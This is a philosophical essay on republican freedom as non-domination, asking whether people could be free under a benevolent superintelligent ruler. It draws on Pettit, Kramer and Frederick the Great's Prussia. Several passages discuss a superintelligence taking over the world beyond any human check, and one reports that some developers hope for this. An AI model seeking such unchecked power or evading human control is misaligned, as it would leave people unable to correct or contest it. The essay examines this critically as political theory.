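# Freedom as non-domination and the benevolent superintelligent master

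## What republicans mean by freedom, and the ruler in question

Freedom as non-domination is the view that people are politically free to the extent that nobody holds unchecked power over their choices. Its defenders call themselves republicans after the Roman republic, to which they trace the idea, and not after any modern party. Their distinctive claim is that someone who lives at another's mercy is unfree even if the other never interferes, and even if the other holds back out of affection.

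Philosophers developed this account with masters, husbands, employers and governments in mind. It is also relevant to a ruler that does not yet exist, a superintelligence with power over everyone and a sincere wish for their good. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Whether anyone could be free under such a ruler depends on what freedom is, and the republican definition competes with a better-known one.

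### Open doors and doorkeepers

The rival view is that freedom is non-interference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, its most influential statement is Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin separated "negative" liberty, roughly being left alone by others, from "positive" liberty, which is self-mastery. He distrusted positive liberty because, if freedom means doing what one's real or better self wants, a government that claims to know that self can coerce people and tell them they are freer for it. He granted that coercing people for their own good might sometimes benefit them, but he refused to call it freedom. Republicans agree, and their conception is also negative, since it requires only the absence of domination. So a superintelligence could not make its subjects free just by knowing better than they do what they really want.

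Philosophers disagree about what must be absent for a choice to be free. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done more than anyone to develop the republican view, and his *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) compares three positions. For Thomas Hobbes, a choice is unfree only when an obstacle, whether a fallen tree or a policeman, prevents the option the chooser prefers. Isaiah Berlin objected that if freedom depended on preference, a prisoner who wanted to get out could become free by learning to love the cell. To rule that out, freedom has to require that every option in a choice be open, including those the chooser doesn't intend to take. Berlin also held that only other agents can take freedom away, not natural obstacles such as trees.

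Pettit then adds a doorkeeper, who leaves every door open but can shut any of them at will. If the doorkeeper's good mood were enough to make a visitor free, a visitor who met a hostile doorkeeper could become free by flattering him, which Pettit calls absurd in a handout on Berlin's image of the doors. This would be the prisoner's trick again, except that the visitor changes the doorkeeper's preferences instead of his own. On this view, freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper.

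Critics since William Paley in 1785 have not accepted the extra step, and have suspected that non-domination is only an obscure name for *secure* non-interference. They would say the doorkeeper is a problem only because the door might shut. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit replies that one can lower that chance by improving the master's character or by reducing the master's power, and that someone with a greatly improved master still has a master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) separates two worries. People have reason to fear interference in proportion to its probability. They also have reason to object to being under someone's power, and this objection does not shrink as the probability shrinks.

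Human goodwill is never very reliable, so with human masters it is hard to separate the worry about harmful interference from the objection to the master's power itself. A superintelligence with perfectly stable benevolence would reduce the probability of harmful interference to nearly zero, leaving only the objection to power. If that objection then looks empty, this is a serious problem for the republican account of freedom.

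### The slave and the citizen

Republicans take their model of unfreedom from Rome, where *dominatio* was the relationship that made a slave (*servus*) dependent on the will of a master (*dominus*). A free person (*liber*) could make a standard range of choices under the protection of the law, whatever anyone else wished. A slave remained a slave however much latitude the master allowed, and the kind slave-owner has been the stock republican example ever since.

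In a political version, an empire rules a colony without giving its people any say, but mostly neglects it. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is non-interference, the revolution made the colonists less free, a conclusion most people find odd. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that the American colonists were in servitude although they were lightly governed, because anyone with the power to take one penny from them could also take their last.

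Pettit (2005), in *Liberty and Leviathan*, attributes much of this old idea's decline to Hobbes. Hobbes persuaded later writers that a power reduces freedom only when it is exercised, and that its exercise reduces freedom in the same way under a democracy as under a dictator. The revival began in the 1980s, when Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, recovered the idea from Machiavelli and the English republicans of the seventeenth century. Pettit built a present-day political theory on it.

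### Pettit's definition of domination

The best-known definition of domination comes from Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). As O'Shea's *Are Workers Dominated?* (2019) sets it out, one party dominates another to the extent that it has "the capacity to interfere", "on an arbitrary basis", "in certain choices that the other is in a position to make".

To interfere with a choice is to remove one of its options, replace it, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Replacing an option usually means attaching a penalty to it. Pettit gives the case of an employer who can dismiss a worker for speaking out for or against the government. Using that power would replace the option of speaking with the worse option of speaking and losing one's job. If an indulgent employer lets the staff say what they like at election time, the worker speaks freely in the ordinary sense, but still speaks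 by permission. The employer's power to dismiss the worker reduces the worker's freedom even when it isn't used.

The capacity to interfere must be real, though, and its holder must know about it. An agent that might one day acquire power over me does not dominate me now. A superintelligence therefore dominates nobody while it is only planned, but it would dominate from its first day in command, even before it had done anything.

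"Arbitrary" power here means unchecked power. It need not be random, wicked or unjustified, and it can have an excellent record. A worker who learns to read the boss's moods perfectly is still under the boss's power. Pettit insists on the difference between an arbitrary power of interference, which is simply an unchecked one, and a power of arbitrary interference, which suggests interference for bad reasons.

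His everyday example is a drinks cupboard. Andrea, who wants to cut down, gives Bob the key and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her that evening, he interferes with her, but on her terms, so he does not dominate her. Simpson (2017) adds in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a keyholder who insists on the same delay out of irritation, or even out of goodwill because it will be good for the drinker, does dominate her. The cupboard stays locked just as long, but the keyholder's will sets the rule instead of the drinker's.

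The last phrase, about "certain choices", means that someone can be dominated in some choices and not in others. Pettit says that lifesavers on a public beach would dominate the beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, though presumably only about swimming. Domination was broader under the old legal doctrine of coverture, which O'Shea describes. A husband could keep his wife from owning property, getting an education or making a contract, and most of her life fell within his discretion.

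### From tracking interests to control

In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to track the other person's interests as that person judges them. Pettit (2006), in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, adds that the relevant interests are those people are disposed to avow, not those they ought to avow. On this account, a ruler who serves people's good as the ruler sees it already interferes arbitrarily.

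It does not so obviously rule out a superintelligence, which might be very good at working out what each person is ready to avow and might then serve exactly that. On a loose reading of the 1997 account, such a ruler does not dominate, since its interference always tracks the right interests. But in a footnote correcting Christopher McMahon, who had written that non-arbitrary interference "tracks" common interests, Pettit replies that it must be *forced* to track them, because tracking could also happen by luck. Nothing forces a ruler that follows people's interests only because it wants to, however steady that desire is. Pettit's model of the constrained interferer is the crew of Ulysses, who keep him tied to the mast because he told them to.

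By the time of *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit had changed his vocabulary. He now described domination, in words O'Shea quotes, as "exposure to another's power of uncontrolled interference". For interference to count as controlled, the people subject to it must have influence that sets its direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a clarification rather than a real change of view. That reading of Pettit seems right, since his 2006 article already describes forced tracking as a kind of control.

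The choice of words matters more for this ruler, though, than it would for a king. "Forced to track" does not specify who or what does the forcing. If engineers built a superintelligence that could not depart from the interests its subjects avow, its own construction would force it to track them, and by the letter of the 1997 formula its power might well count as non-arbitrary. Under the 2012 formula, it also matters whether the subjects have any control over the ruler, and they may have none even if it tracks their interests perfectly.

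Pettit's own work is not entirely clear on how far a built-in limit could count as a check. Simpson quotes him as holding that domination "can only be contained by external checks", so a sincere moral conviction against interfering is not enough. Yet Simpson also cites a 2008 essay in which an internal check is enough if it disables the agent as a phobia does. It would be odd to call a ruler a master if it were disabled from interfering in that way.

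Republicans also disagree about what makes power non-arbitrary. Frank Lovett and others hold a procedural view, on which effective rules known to all concerned must reliably control the power. Pettit and many others hold a democratic view, on which the people concerned must control it, directly or indirectly. The power of a superintelligence that always followed published rules would come much closer to being non-arbitrary on Lovett's definition than on Pettit's.

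### Free persons, bullies and states

Republicans want people to be secure in their basic liberties, which are the choices that a society must secure equally for all if its members are to be free persons. They do not ask for security against every power in every choice, which no one could have. Pettit lists thought, religion, speech, association and movement, along with owning and trading under accepted rules and changing one's job. Everyone must be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time, which rules out driving on whichever side of the road one likes. It must also keep its appeal when many people exercise it. Addressing an assembled audience whenever one likes does not qualify, since nobody would enjoy it if the others were all talking too. The detailed list varies between societies, and law and custom have to specify it.

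Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge how secure people must be to count as free. They have the status of free persons when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the others' power. The test allows for differences of wealth, so one person may fly privately while another takes the bus. It depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, not on how they feel. Cringing before a harmless neighbour does not make a timid man unfree, and a defiant slave who stares down the master is still a slave. So a population living under a superintelligence would not pass the test merely because it was relaxed and unafraid.

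Pettit distinguishes two threats to the basic liberties. He uses the Roman word *dominium* for private domination, the power people hold over one another as employers, spouses, creditors or local bullies, and *imperium* for public domination, the power of whoever governs. The usual remedy for private domination is a state strong enough to enforce its laws, but such a state is also strong enough to dominate its citizens, so they need control over it. Pettit has a separate standard for whether they have that control, the tough-luck test, under which people who lose a decision should have good reason to attribute it to bad luck and not to a hostile will. A superintelligence that governed could in principle end all private domination and still leave the problem of *imperium* unsolved, or make it much worse.

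### A ruler that means well

The ruler in question is superintelligent and wants what is good for people. It is also so powerful that no court, army, electorate, company or other human institution could stop it or make it change course. No such ruler exists. The cases vary this description, and in some of them humans regain part of their power.

On the standard republican view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), only agents can dominate, so a machine can dominate people only if it is an agent. The weather, for example, can ruin a life without dominating anyone. Some present-day systems are hard to classify, such as the software that assigns warehouse workers their loads and cuts their hours, because it is not obvious that anyone's will is at work in it. A superintelligent ruler is easier to classify. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably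 bring about its goals as circumstances vary, guided by its representation of those circumstances. A superintelligent ruler would easily meet this standard, which doesn't require consciousness or a human body.

Other theories of what is wrong with mastery fit this case less well. Niko Kolodny, whose book Pettit answers in the 2026 paper, thinks the deeper complaint is about inferiority, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. On his account, only individual, natural persons can stand in that relation, so his main complaint would not apply to a machine. He allows, though, that subjection to an "alien power" may be objectionable.

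Domination comes in degrees, and this ruler would rank near the top on most of the scales Pettit lists. Its advantage would last, unlike a mugger's, which passes in a minute. It could interfere with almost no effort or risk to itself, and in every available way. Misrepresentation is especially important because a mind so far ahead of its subjects might shape what they believed about their options without their noticing.

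But some people want this, or something close to it. According to Borretti's essay *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (August 2026), many AI developers and safety researchers hope to solve alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to have the right goals), build a superintelligence, and let it take over the world for humanity's benefit. Some say so openly, arguing that the machines will be wiser and more moral than people. Others mention Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines run everything while humans enjoy themselves. Borretti compares this hope to the belief that politics needs only the right totalitarian dictator, who will choose the right successor, and so on forever. Borretti says people would laugh at that belief until someone replaced "dictator" with "aligned" superintelligence. The essay estimates that tens of thousands of people share the hope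 but cites no survey, so it is better evidence that the hope exists than of how common it is.

Its complaint also differs slightly from the republican one. Borretti objects to a way of arguing in which people answer any objection to the machine utopia by saying that a *truly* aligned system would have taken care of it. A republican can grant that the system is truly aligned, that it is the right dictator and will always have the right successors, and still object that its subjects have a dictator. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who has argued that a friendly AI would turn humans into something like its pets, makes this objection to superintelligence directly.

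A defender of the ruler might make any of four claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the ruler is kind, and the second is that it hardly ever interferes. The third is that it is bound by a charter, a fixed set of limits and guarantees that it cannot break. The fourth is that people can contest its decisions through channels that can really change or reverse them. These claims are independent of one another. A kind ruler may interfere constantly, as loving parents do, and a ruler may leave people alone because it is indifferent to them. A charter can bind a ruler without giving its subjects any way to contest its decisions, and a ruler whose decisions people can overturn may still interfere a great deal.

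They also bear on different parts of Pettit's definition. Kindness and restraint concern what the ruler wants and does, and neither reduces its capacity to interfere. A charter that really bound the ruler would reduce that capacity, at least over the choices it covered. Contestation would bear on whether the ruler's power is controlled, but only if the channels worked against the ruler's will, and it is hard to see what could make them do so when the ruler is stronger than every human institution.

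## The kind slave-owner and the gentle giant

Republican theorists rest much of their theory on the case of a slave whose owner never gives him orders or punishes him, so that he lives much as a free man would. If only interference takes freedom away, this slave is free. Republicans find that absurd, and conclude that a master's kindness or restraint cannot make anyone free.

### From the household to the kingdom

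Pettit's domestic version of the case comes from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879). Torvald Helmer dotes on his wife Nora and indulges her in nearly everything, though he forbids macaroons. The law of the time gave husbands wide power over their wives, so Torvald could withdraw Nora's easy life whenever he chose. The preprint *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* makes the general point that a wife in a patriarchal marriage is under her husband's arbitrary power however kind he is, because the power comes from the structure of marriage and society.

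The play is an awkward illustration, though, because Torvald's kindness gives way. Years earlier, Nora had borrowed money for a journey that saved his life, and had forged her father's signature because a wife could not borrow without her husband's consent. When Torvald finds out, he declares her unfit to bring up their children, then forgives her as soon as the danger of scandal has passed. She leaves him. A reader could fairly conclude that the trouble was Torvald's unreliable goodwill. On the republican argument, Nora would still be unfree in his house even if he had forgiven her at once, every time.

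The argument from such cases goes roughly like this:

1. The kind owner does not interfere with the slave.
2. The slave is unfree all the same.
3. So a person can be unfree without suffering any interference.
4. What makes the slave unfree is the owner's power to interfere at will, since that is what remains when the interference has gone.
5. Kindness changes how the owner uses this power and does not reduce it, so kindness cannot make the slave free.

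Early modern writers used the argument against kings and empires. Algernon Sidney, an English republican executed in 1683, wrote his *Discourses Concerning Government* in answer to Robert Filmer's claim that kings rule as fathers. Sidney wrote that the servant of the best and gentlest man is as much a slave as the servant of the worst. Richard Price, a Welsh minister who took the American side in the 1770s, said that people under the power of masters are not free, however fairly and kindly the masters treat them. He thought this was true of communities as well as individuals. Price extended the principle from households to colonies, and applying it to a superintelligence extends it in the same way.

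Some critics argue that even a kind owner interferes with the slave. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, points out that a prison wall restricts a prisoner who sits still all day just as much as one who pushes against it, and that a law restricts even people who never break it. Goldwater concludes that a slave cannot have a non-interfering master, just as a prisoner cannot have a non-interfering cell. Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, notes that a slave cannot vote, stand for office or make a contract without the owner's approval, and that officials will stop him from trying even if the owner would not.

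That seems a good answer about slaves, but it transfers badly to a superintelligence. A wall confines a prisoner only in the sense that it *would* stop him if he pushed, and a ruler that would let people do whatever they chose is not much like a wall. Under Goldwater's reasoning, the ruler counts as interfering only where it would resist, most obviously if people tried to replace it.

Alternatively, the slave may have a valid complaint that is not about freedom. Moen reports Fabian Wendt's view that slavery is wrong because one person owns another, which is unjust even if it takes away none of the slave's options. A superintelligence could rule without owning anybody. If ownership explains our reaction to the kind slave-owner, we can infer little from that reaction about a superintelligent ruler, so republicans need a case in which someone has a slave-owner's power over people without owning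 them.

### The giant in the cave

Matthew Kramer, a legal and political philosopher at Cambridge, described the gentle giant as an objection to the idea of freedom as non-domination. The giant lives in a village and could easily make himself its tyrant, but he prefers a cave far from everyone and loathes the thought of dealing with people, let alone ordering them about. Kramer puts the chance of his interfering at "effectively zero". The villagers know he has this power and won't use it, and they get on with their lives.

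In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) thinks the giant hardly reduces anyone's freedom. He calls it "distortive rather than illuminating" to hold that such a recluse has severely curtailed his neighbours' freedom. He adds that the recluse's power need not be physical. It could come from talents or lineage that would attract loyal followers if he allowed them, so the case covers any overwhelming advantage that its holder has no wish to use.

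Quentin Skinner, whom Moen quotes, answers that the community is "wholly enslaved" if the giant could interfere at will and with impunity. Pettit similarly says that anyone in such a position dominates others whether he likes it or not. This is consistent, but it is much harder to believe than the verdict on the slave. Nobody in the village asks permission for anything, so if they are enslaved, the word no longer implies most of what made the original case persuasive.

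Moen supports this point with Pettit's own eyeball test. By that test the villagers look free, since they seem to have no good reason to fear the giant, and deferring to someone who never listens would be pointless. Pettit could reply that the test requires security, and that the villagers' only security is the giant's temperament. But then the giant's power alone would make them unfree, and the test would add nothing.

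Gerald Gaus devised an even more remote case, which the preprint on distant threats discusses at length. A former Soviet general in Ukraine keeps a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus had never heard of him, and found it hard to believe that his own freedom increased when the general finally gave them up. Some republicans avoid this result by saying that domination requires a social relationship, in which people have to take account of each other in deciding what to do. The preprint rejects this argument because a person can depend on someone's goodwill without knowing it. It accepts that the general dominated everyone in range and treats the case as evidence of faulty institutions, since nobody was monitoring the missiles or forcing him to consider anyone's interests.

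The giant and the general are both bystanders, which limits what their cases show about a ruler. The giant makes no decisions about the village. A superintelligence that governs would decide the laws and who gets what, so its subjects would have their options because it chose to leave or make them available. In that respect it is more like the kind slave-owner, though it is like the giant in how reliably it restrains itself.

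### Freedom as a matter of probability

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson argue in *Freedom from Fear* (2007) that freedom depends on how probable interference is. In their opening example, a city ordinance forbids them to paint a house white. The ordinance affects their freedom well before a constable comes to the door, so actual interference is too narrow a measure. Yet it would be silly to fear the slightest chance that a constable might come. They define freedom as "the absence of any probable external impediments to action". Goldwater quotes the two positions they reject, which define freedom as the absence of *actual* or of *possible* impediments. Carter and Shnayderman, in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, similarly describe liberals and republicans as disagreeing over whether to look at more or less probable constraints or at the mere possibility of constraint.

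This view easily explains why an ordinary slave is unfree, because slave-owners are very likely to interfere. It had seemed to have trouble with a slave who makes interference less likely by flattering his owner, as the visitor flattered the doorkeeper. Pettit calls this "liberation by ingratiation".

Ian Carter and Kramer answer that a person's overall freedom depends on *combinations* of options, the things someone can do together or one after another. Suppose an owner will lock the slave up on Tuesday if he goes out on Monday. The slave can still go out on Monday, but he can't also visit a friend on Tuesday. The threat removes every plan that combines going out on Monday with being out on Tuesday. Kramer's definition also counts other people's dispositions, so a master who *would* lock the door makes the slave unfree to leave even if the slave never tries.

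Having to placate someone works in the same way. In Kramer's example, retold in Moen's *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (2023), Barry the bully won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has grovelled for a while. Grovelling does not give Ernest a new freedom. He was already free to eat the apple after grovelling, and whether or not he grovels, Barry has removed the option of eating it without grovelling. Pettit concedes that this reduces the difficulty but denies that it removes it. Moen thinks it does remove it, and seems right. Counting the combinations of actions open to Ernest already captures what he loses by having to flatter Barry, so no separate idea of domination is needed.

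But that reply works only for masters who want something. An owner who needs no flattery and punishes nothing removes few or no plans, so Carter and Kramer have to say that his slave has lost little or no freedom.

### Three masters and a citizen

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a person chooses each day between working in the garden, visiting a friend and going to a political meeting. Over two days there are nine possible plans, such as the garden followed by the meeting. Let *p* be the chance that whoever has power over this person blocks the chosen option on any given day. If the two days are independent, each plan succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)², so on average 9(1 − *p*)² plans are open.

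A moody owner blocks the slave's choice one day in five, and a kind owner one day in a thousand. The superintelligence has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so. The comparison is with a citizen who has adequate control over the government and whose neighbours are subject to well-enforced laws, but who still suffers some crime or bullying one day in ten thousand.

| Who might interfere | Chance on a given day | Average plans open, out of nine | Dominated, on the republican view? |
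|---|---|---|---|
| Moody owner | 1 in 5 | 5.76 | Yes |
| Kind owner | 1 in 1,000 | 8.98 | Yes |
| The citizen's neighbours | 1 in 10,000 | 8.998 | No |
| Superintelligence | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 8.99999998 | Yes |

Placation makes the moody owner worse. If he also locks the slave up on Tuesday for attending a meeting on Monday, three of the nine plans disappear, and the average falls from 5.76 to 3.84. The superintelligence imposes no such penalties. (Kramer's full measure is more complicated, since it also counts combinations of things that people are unfree to do.)

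On the narrowest view, only actual interference reduces freedom, so the moody owner's slave is perfectly free on any day the owner doesn't interfere. Hardly anyone in this debate defends that view. On the probability view, freedom increases with each row of the table, and the subject of the superintelligence is *freer than the citizen*. Over eighty years, the moody owner would block the slave about 5,800 times, and the kind owner would do so about 29 times. The citizen would suffer about three interferences. The subject of the superintelligence would have roughly a one in 34,000 chance of suffering even one in that time.

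Republicans instead rank the citizen first, even though the citizen suffers more interference than the superintelligence's subject. They count everyone else as dominated. They can still say that the moody owner's slave is worse off than the kind owner's, because Pettit accepts that a higher probability of interference makes domination worse.

The superintelligence's one-in-a-billion daily chance of interfering with any given person is compatible with two different risks. If the chances were independent, a population of eight billion would suffer about eight interferences a day. A single ruler's failures might instead affect everyone at once. Almost every day would then pass without interference, but each day there would be a one-in-a-billion chance that everybody would lose their options together. The average number of interferences is the same, so on the probability view each person is equally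 free either way, though most people would want to know which kind of risk they were running.

### Pettit's answers

Pettit replied to the probability view in *Freedom and Probability* (2008). He agrees that it would be "utterly irrational" to demand that interference be impossible. But people need interference to carry penalties or other burdens heavy enough that nobody can interfere just because they feel like it. A court can impose these on the slave-owner once it frees the slave. Nobody can impose them on a superintelligence stronger than every human institution, so on this account it still dominates people even if the chance that it will interfere is one in a trillion.

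Pettit also separates threats according to whether anyone already has the power to carry them out. The preprint on distant threats sets out this position, which he calls "bounded probabilism". If an agent can already interfere at will, freedom requires removing that power, however unlikely the agent is to use it. If an agent might only acquire such a power in future, the threat should be judged by its probability, and people can reasonably ignore remote ones.

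In the 2026 paper, Pettit sharpens this into a contrast between what is possible *for* an agent and what is merely possible. It is possible *for* the giant to rule his village now, so his neighbours are under his power. If it is only possible *that* a giant will one day move into another village, the people there are not under anyone's power, even if they are more likely to end up being ruled. Niko Kolodny had mocked republicans as "possibilists" who fret about being treated badly in some counterfactual world. Pettit answers that the giant's power is a fact about the actual world, just as his height is. The distinction also lets Pettit resist the charge that domination is everywhere, because people who might one day band together do not yet form an agent with power over anyone.

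So it matters where the one chance in a billion comes from. If it is the chance that an existing ruler will decide to interfere, Pettit objects to the ruler's power to do so, whatever the odds. If it is the chance that someone will one day build such a ruler, Pettit would call it a remote risk that people can ignore. A critic will ask why two equally tiny chances of the same harm should be treated so differently. Pettit has to answer that in the first case people already live by someone's permission.

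That answer rebuts the charge that republicans are worried about an imaginary danger. It does not show that living by permission is bad, or a loss of freedom, when the permission will never be withdrawn. To show that, Pettit still relies on the reader's reaction to the kind slave-owner, but every real slave-owner who might have prompted that reaction had a much greater than one-in-a-billion chance of withdrawing permission.

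### Harbour's dilemma

The reaction is also less dependable when people welcome the power over them. Harbour (2012), in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty*, argues that Pettit's response to Carter and Kramer leaves Pettit with two unattractive choices. He can concede that domination does not limit people's freedom when they regard it as consistent with their own best interests, or accept that people can be forced to be free, which he explicitly wants to avoid.

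Suppose a woman has thought carefully about a popular superintelligent ruler, likes it, and believes that living under it serves her interests better than anything else would. If her own judgment of her interests settles whether she is free, then she is free, and so is a slave who sincerely thinks the same about a kind owner. That contradicts the theory's original example, in which the kind owner's slave is unfree. If the woman's judgment does not settle the question, then she is unfree even though she approves of the ruler, and abolishing it over her protests would make her freer.

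Pettit's other commitments lead him towards this last result, since his eyeball test does not depend on how people feel, and he says in the 2026 paper that people can be dominated without knowing it or minding. The result may not be so bad for him. Abolishing slavery freed some slaves who had not asked for it, and few people now find that sinister. Berlin worried about coercing people in the name of their own freedom, whereas the abolitionists removed a master. Still, overthrowing a well-loved ruler would take away an arrangement that many people had chosen, and republicans ought to admit that this is a real loss to those people.

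Harbour argues that domination and negative liberty are sometimes compatible, and that neither Pettit nor his critics explain the liberty that dominated people lose. Harbour therefore does not think the probability view is right just because Pettit's view fails.

### When the two views recommend different things

The dispute might still make no practical difference. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, says that he and Kramer were criticizing what republicans mean by freedom, not the policies they favour. Carter's stronger "equivalent-judgments thesis" is that people who use the two different concepts of freedom will still agree about how free someone is and how a society should promote freedom.

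Moen's dissertation tests the thesis on four kinds of domination. In one, the master would stop the slave from doing something if the slave tried; in another, he would punish the slave afterwards; and in a third, the slave has to curry favour with him. The two views coincide in these three cases, because in each the master has removed options or combinations of options. They can differ only in the fourth, where the master is so benevolent or indifferent that his power has no effect on what anyone can do.

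For most human purposes, then, both views support the same institutions. Reliably enforced rights reduce the chance of interference, as Kramer wants, and let people look each other in the eye, as Pettit wants. To get a distinctive policy, Moen argues, republicans must demand protection even where it adds nothing to what people can do. In the giant's village, people could reasonably object to guards and courts that would restrict him and take up the time of the villagers who had to run them, all to prevent something that was not going to happen. Protection this strong would also need citizens who valued vigilance very highly, and a state that trained them to do so could no longer be neutral between different ways of life. Republicans must therefore either settle for the same policies as their rivals or adopt a distinctive but less attractive ideal, a choice Moen calls the republican dilemma.

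Moen argues in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2023) that the republican requirement of protection is too vague for us to say definitively whether anyone could meet it.

Moen's fourth kind of master is rare among humans, but under a dependable superintelligence everyone alive would have one. The probability view and the republican view would then recommend opposite policies. For example, someone might propose giving a human council a veto over the ruler. Councils make mistakes and have factions, so the veto would probably bring in more interference than one day in a billion. Anyone who measures freedom by probability, and who believes that figure, should vote against the council, while a republican should vote for it and accept the extra interference.

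Much depends on the words "who believes the figure", because the one in a billion is a stipulation, and nobody would have reason to trust such a number for an untested ruler. While people were unsure of the odds, someone on Kramer's side would want checks on the ruler for much the same reasons as Pettit. The two sides disagree only once the ruler's benevolence is known to be reliable. Kramer then takes kindness and restraint to settle whether people are free, so his villagers have lost no freedom worth measuring. Pettit thinks they settle only how frightened people should be. His verdict is more convincing about a ruler than about a giant in a cave, because a ruler makes decisions for his subjects, and no degree of reliability gives them a say. Kramer can agree that they have no say and still deny that this makes them unfree.

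## Frederick the Great's Prussia and Kant's case against paternal government

Prussia under Frederick II, or Frederick the Great, is a better test of benevolent rule than a story about a giant in a cave. Frederick reigned from 1740 to 1786 with no parliament or court that could overrule him, and he seems to have sincerely wanted to govern for his subjects' good. Historians call this kind of rule enlightened absolutism. He worked long hours, restricted judicial torture in his first week as king and tolerated most religions. He also invaded Silesia within seven months, so his benevolence was mainly limited to his own subjects. Prussian lawyers tried to write down limits on the crown, and the philosopher Immanuel Kant, though he admired Frederick, argued that no government may treat its subjects as children.

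### The first servant of the state

In *Anti-Machiavel*, a reply to Machiavelli's *The Prince* that he wrote shortly before he came to the throne, Frederick said that a sovereign is only the first servant of his people and not their absolute master. He repeated versions of the "first servant" phrase for the rest of his life. Treuherz, in *Useful Lies*, reads the book as a defence of absolute monarchy, provided the monarch is benevolent. Frederick wrote with feeling about the misery of a people whose freedom depends on a prince's caprice, but he proposed a better prince as the remedy.

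In a 1777 essay, Frederick added that a king should act as if he had to account to his fellow citizens at every moment. But he did not have to, and they could not dismiss him. Treuherz objects that the case for absolute monarchy fails if everything depends on the luck of getting a kind and caring prince. This objection is about reliability, so it would not apply to a ruler whose kindness was certain.

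Frederick also thought that rulers could decide how much truth their subjects needed. In 1770 he told the mathematician Jean d'Alembert that the common people had to be left to their errors. Their correspondence led to a prize competition at the Berlin Academy in 1780 on whether it is useful to deceive the people, and the Academy split the prize between a writer who answered yes and one who answered no. A ruler who misrepresents people's options to them interferes with them in Pettit's sense, even if the lie is kind and believing it makes them happier.

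### The miller Arnold affair

In his political testament of 1752, Frederick resolved never to disturb the course of a lawsuit. In the courts, he wrote, the laws must speak and the sovereign must be silent. He broke this resolution, as the legal scholar Ingo Müller describes in the 2018 anniversary volume (*Jubiläumsschrift*) of the Kammergericht, the high court in Berlin.

Christian Arnold ran a watermill in Pommerzig, a village now in western Poland. In 1770 a neighbouring landowner made three fish ponds upstream. Arnold fell behind with his rent and said the ponds had taken his water. His landlord, Count Schmettau, sued him and won in the manorial court, which was under Schmettau's authority. The court seized Arnold's cows and jailed him, and the mill eventually went to auction. Arnold sued Schmettau in the provincial court at Küstrin and lost there too.

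In August 1779 Arnold took a petition to Potsdam and got an audience. Frederick distrusted lawyers, so he sent an army colonel to investigate. The colonel sided with the miller, but the provincial judge who went with him did not. Frederick then let Arnold appeal to the Kammergericht free of charge. On 8 December the court ruled against him, on the ground that someone who exercises his own right wrongs no one else.

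Three days later Frederick summoned his chancellor and the three judges who had written the ruling. He dismissed the chancellor, sent the judges to the city jail, and ordered the arrest of four Küstrin judges and the manorial judge. He told the Kammergericht's criminal panel to try them, but it investigated and found nothing blameworthy. He then told his minister Karl Abraham von Zedlitz to have them sentenced to at least a year in a fortress, and Zedlitz refused. So on 1 January 1780 the king decided the case himself. He released two of the judges and sentenced the other six to a year in the fortress at Spandau, of which they served about nine months. He also made judges pay for Arnold's losses.

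Frederick's motives were good. He said that everyone, whatever their rank or wealth, should have impartial justice, and he thought the judges had sided with the gentry against a poor man. Much of Europe agreed with him. Müller repeats reports that Catherine the Great called him the Solomon of the North and that the sultan of Morocco released his Prussian prisoners without ransom. Berlin society, however, mostly took the judges' side.

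Frederick was probably wrong about the case. Kuhli (2013), in *Power and Law in Enlightened Absolutism*, says that the king's accusation against the judges later turned out to be mistaken. After Frederick died in 1786, his nephew, Frederick William II, annulled the sentences, restored the judges to office and repaid them. A higher tribunal reheard the dispute and found that Arnold had not proved his loss of water. Arnold's family still kept the mill for another century, and scholars of Prussian law still argue about who was right. Kuhli notes that the nephew never denied his uncle's right to make such a decision, and said only that false reports had misled Frederick.

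The republican objection holds whoever was right about the water. Even if Arnold's claim had been sound, the judges would have kept their offices and their liberty only while the king allowed it, and Arnold would have owed his mill to the king's favour. They had all been in that position since 1740. The vow of 1752 did not change it, because Frederick could drop the vow whenever he liked. Many people resisted him but could not stop him. The Kammergericht's president reportedly told Frederick that, under his own legal code, judges should ignore royal orders, and Zedlitz kept his post after refusing one.

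A French biography of Frederick, published the year after his death, contains a more flattering story about a miller. The king is annoyed by the clatter of a windmill near his palace and threatens to take the mill without paying. The miller replies that the king could do so, if it were not for the Kammergericht in Berlin. The story is a legend, and in the real case the miller needed the king's help against the Kammergericht.

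### The clause that the king struck out

Frederick's new justice minister persuaded him that Prussia needed better laws as well as better judges, and the jurist Carl Gottlieb Svarez did most of the drafting. Svarez objected to the *Machtspruch*, or royal dictum, by which a king decided a pending civil case himself or told the court what to decide. According to Kuhli, Svarez argued that a king cannot be expected to know every legal rule, so his decision might well be wrong and endanger his subjects' civil liberty. Svarez also argued that judging lawsuits would take up time the king needed for governing.

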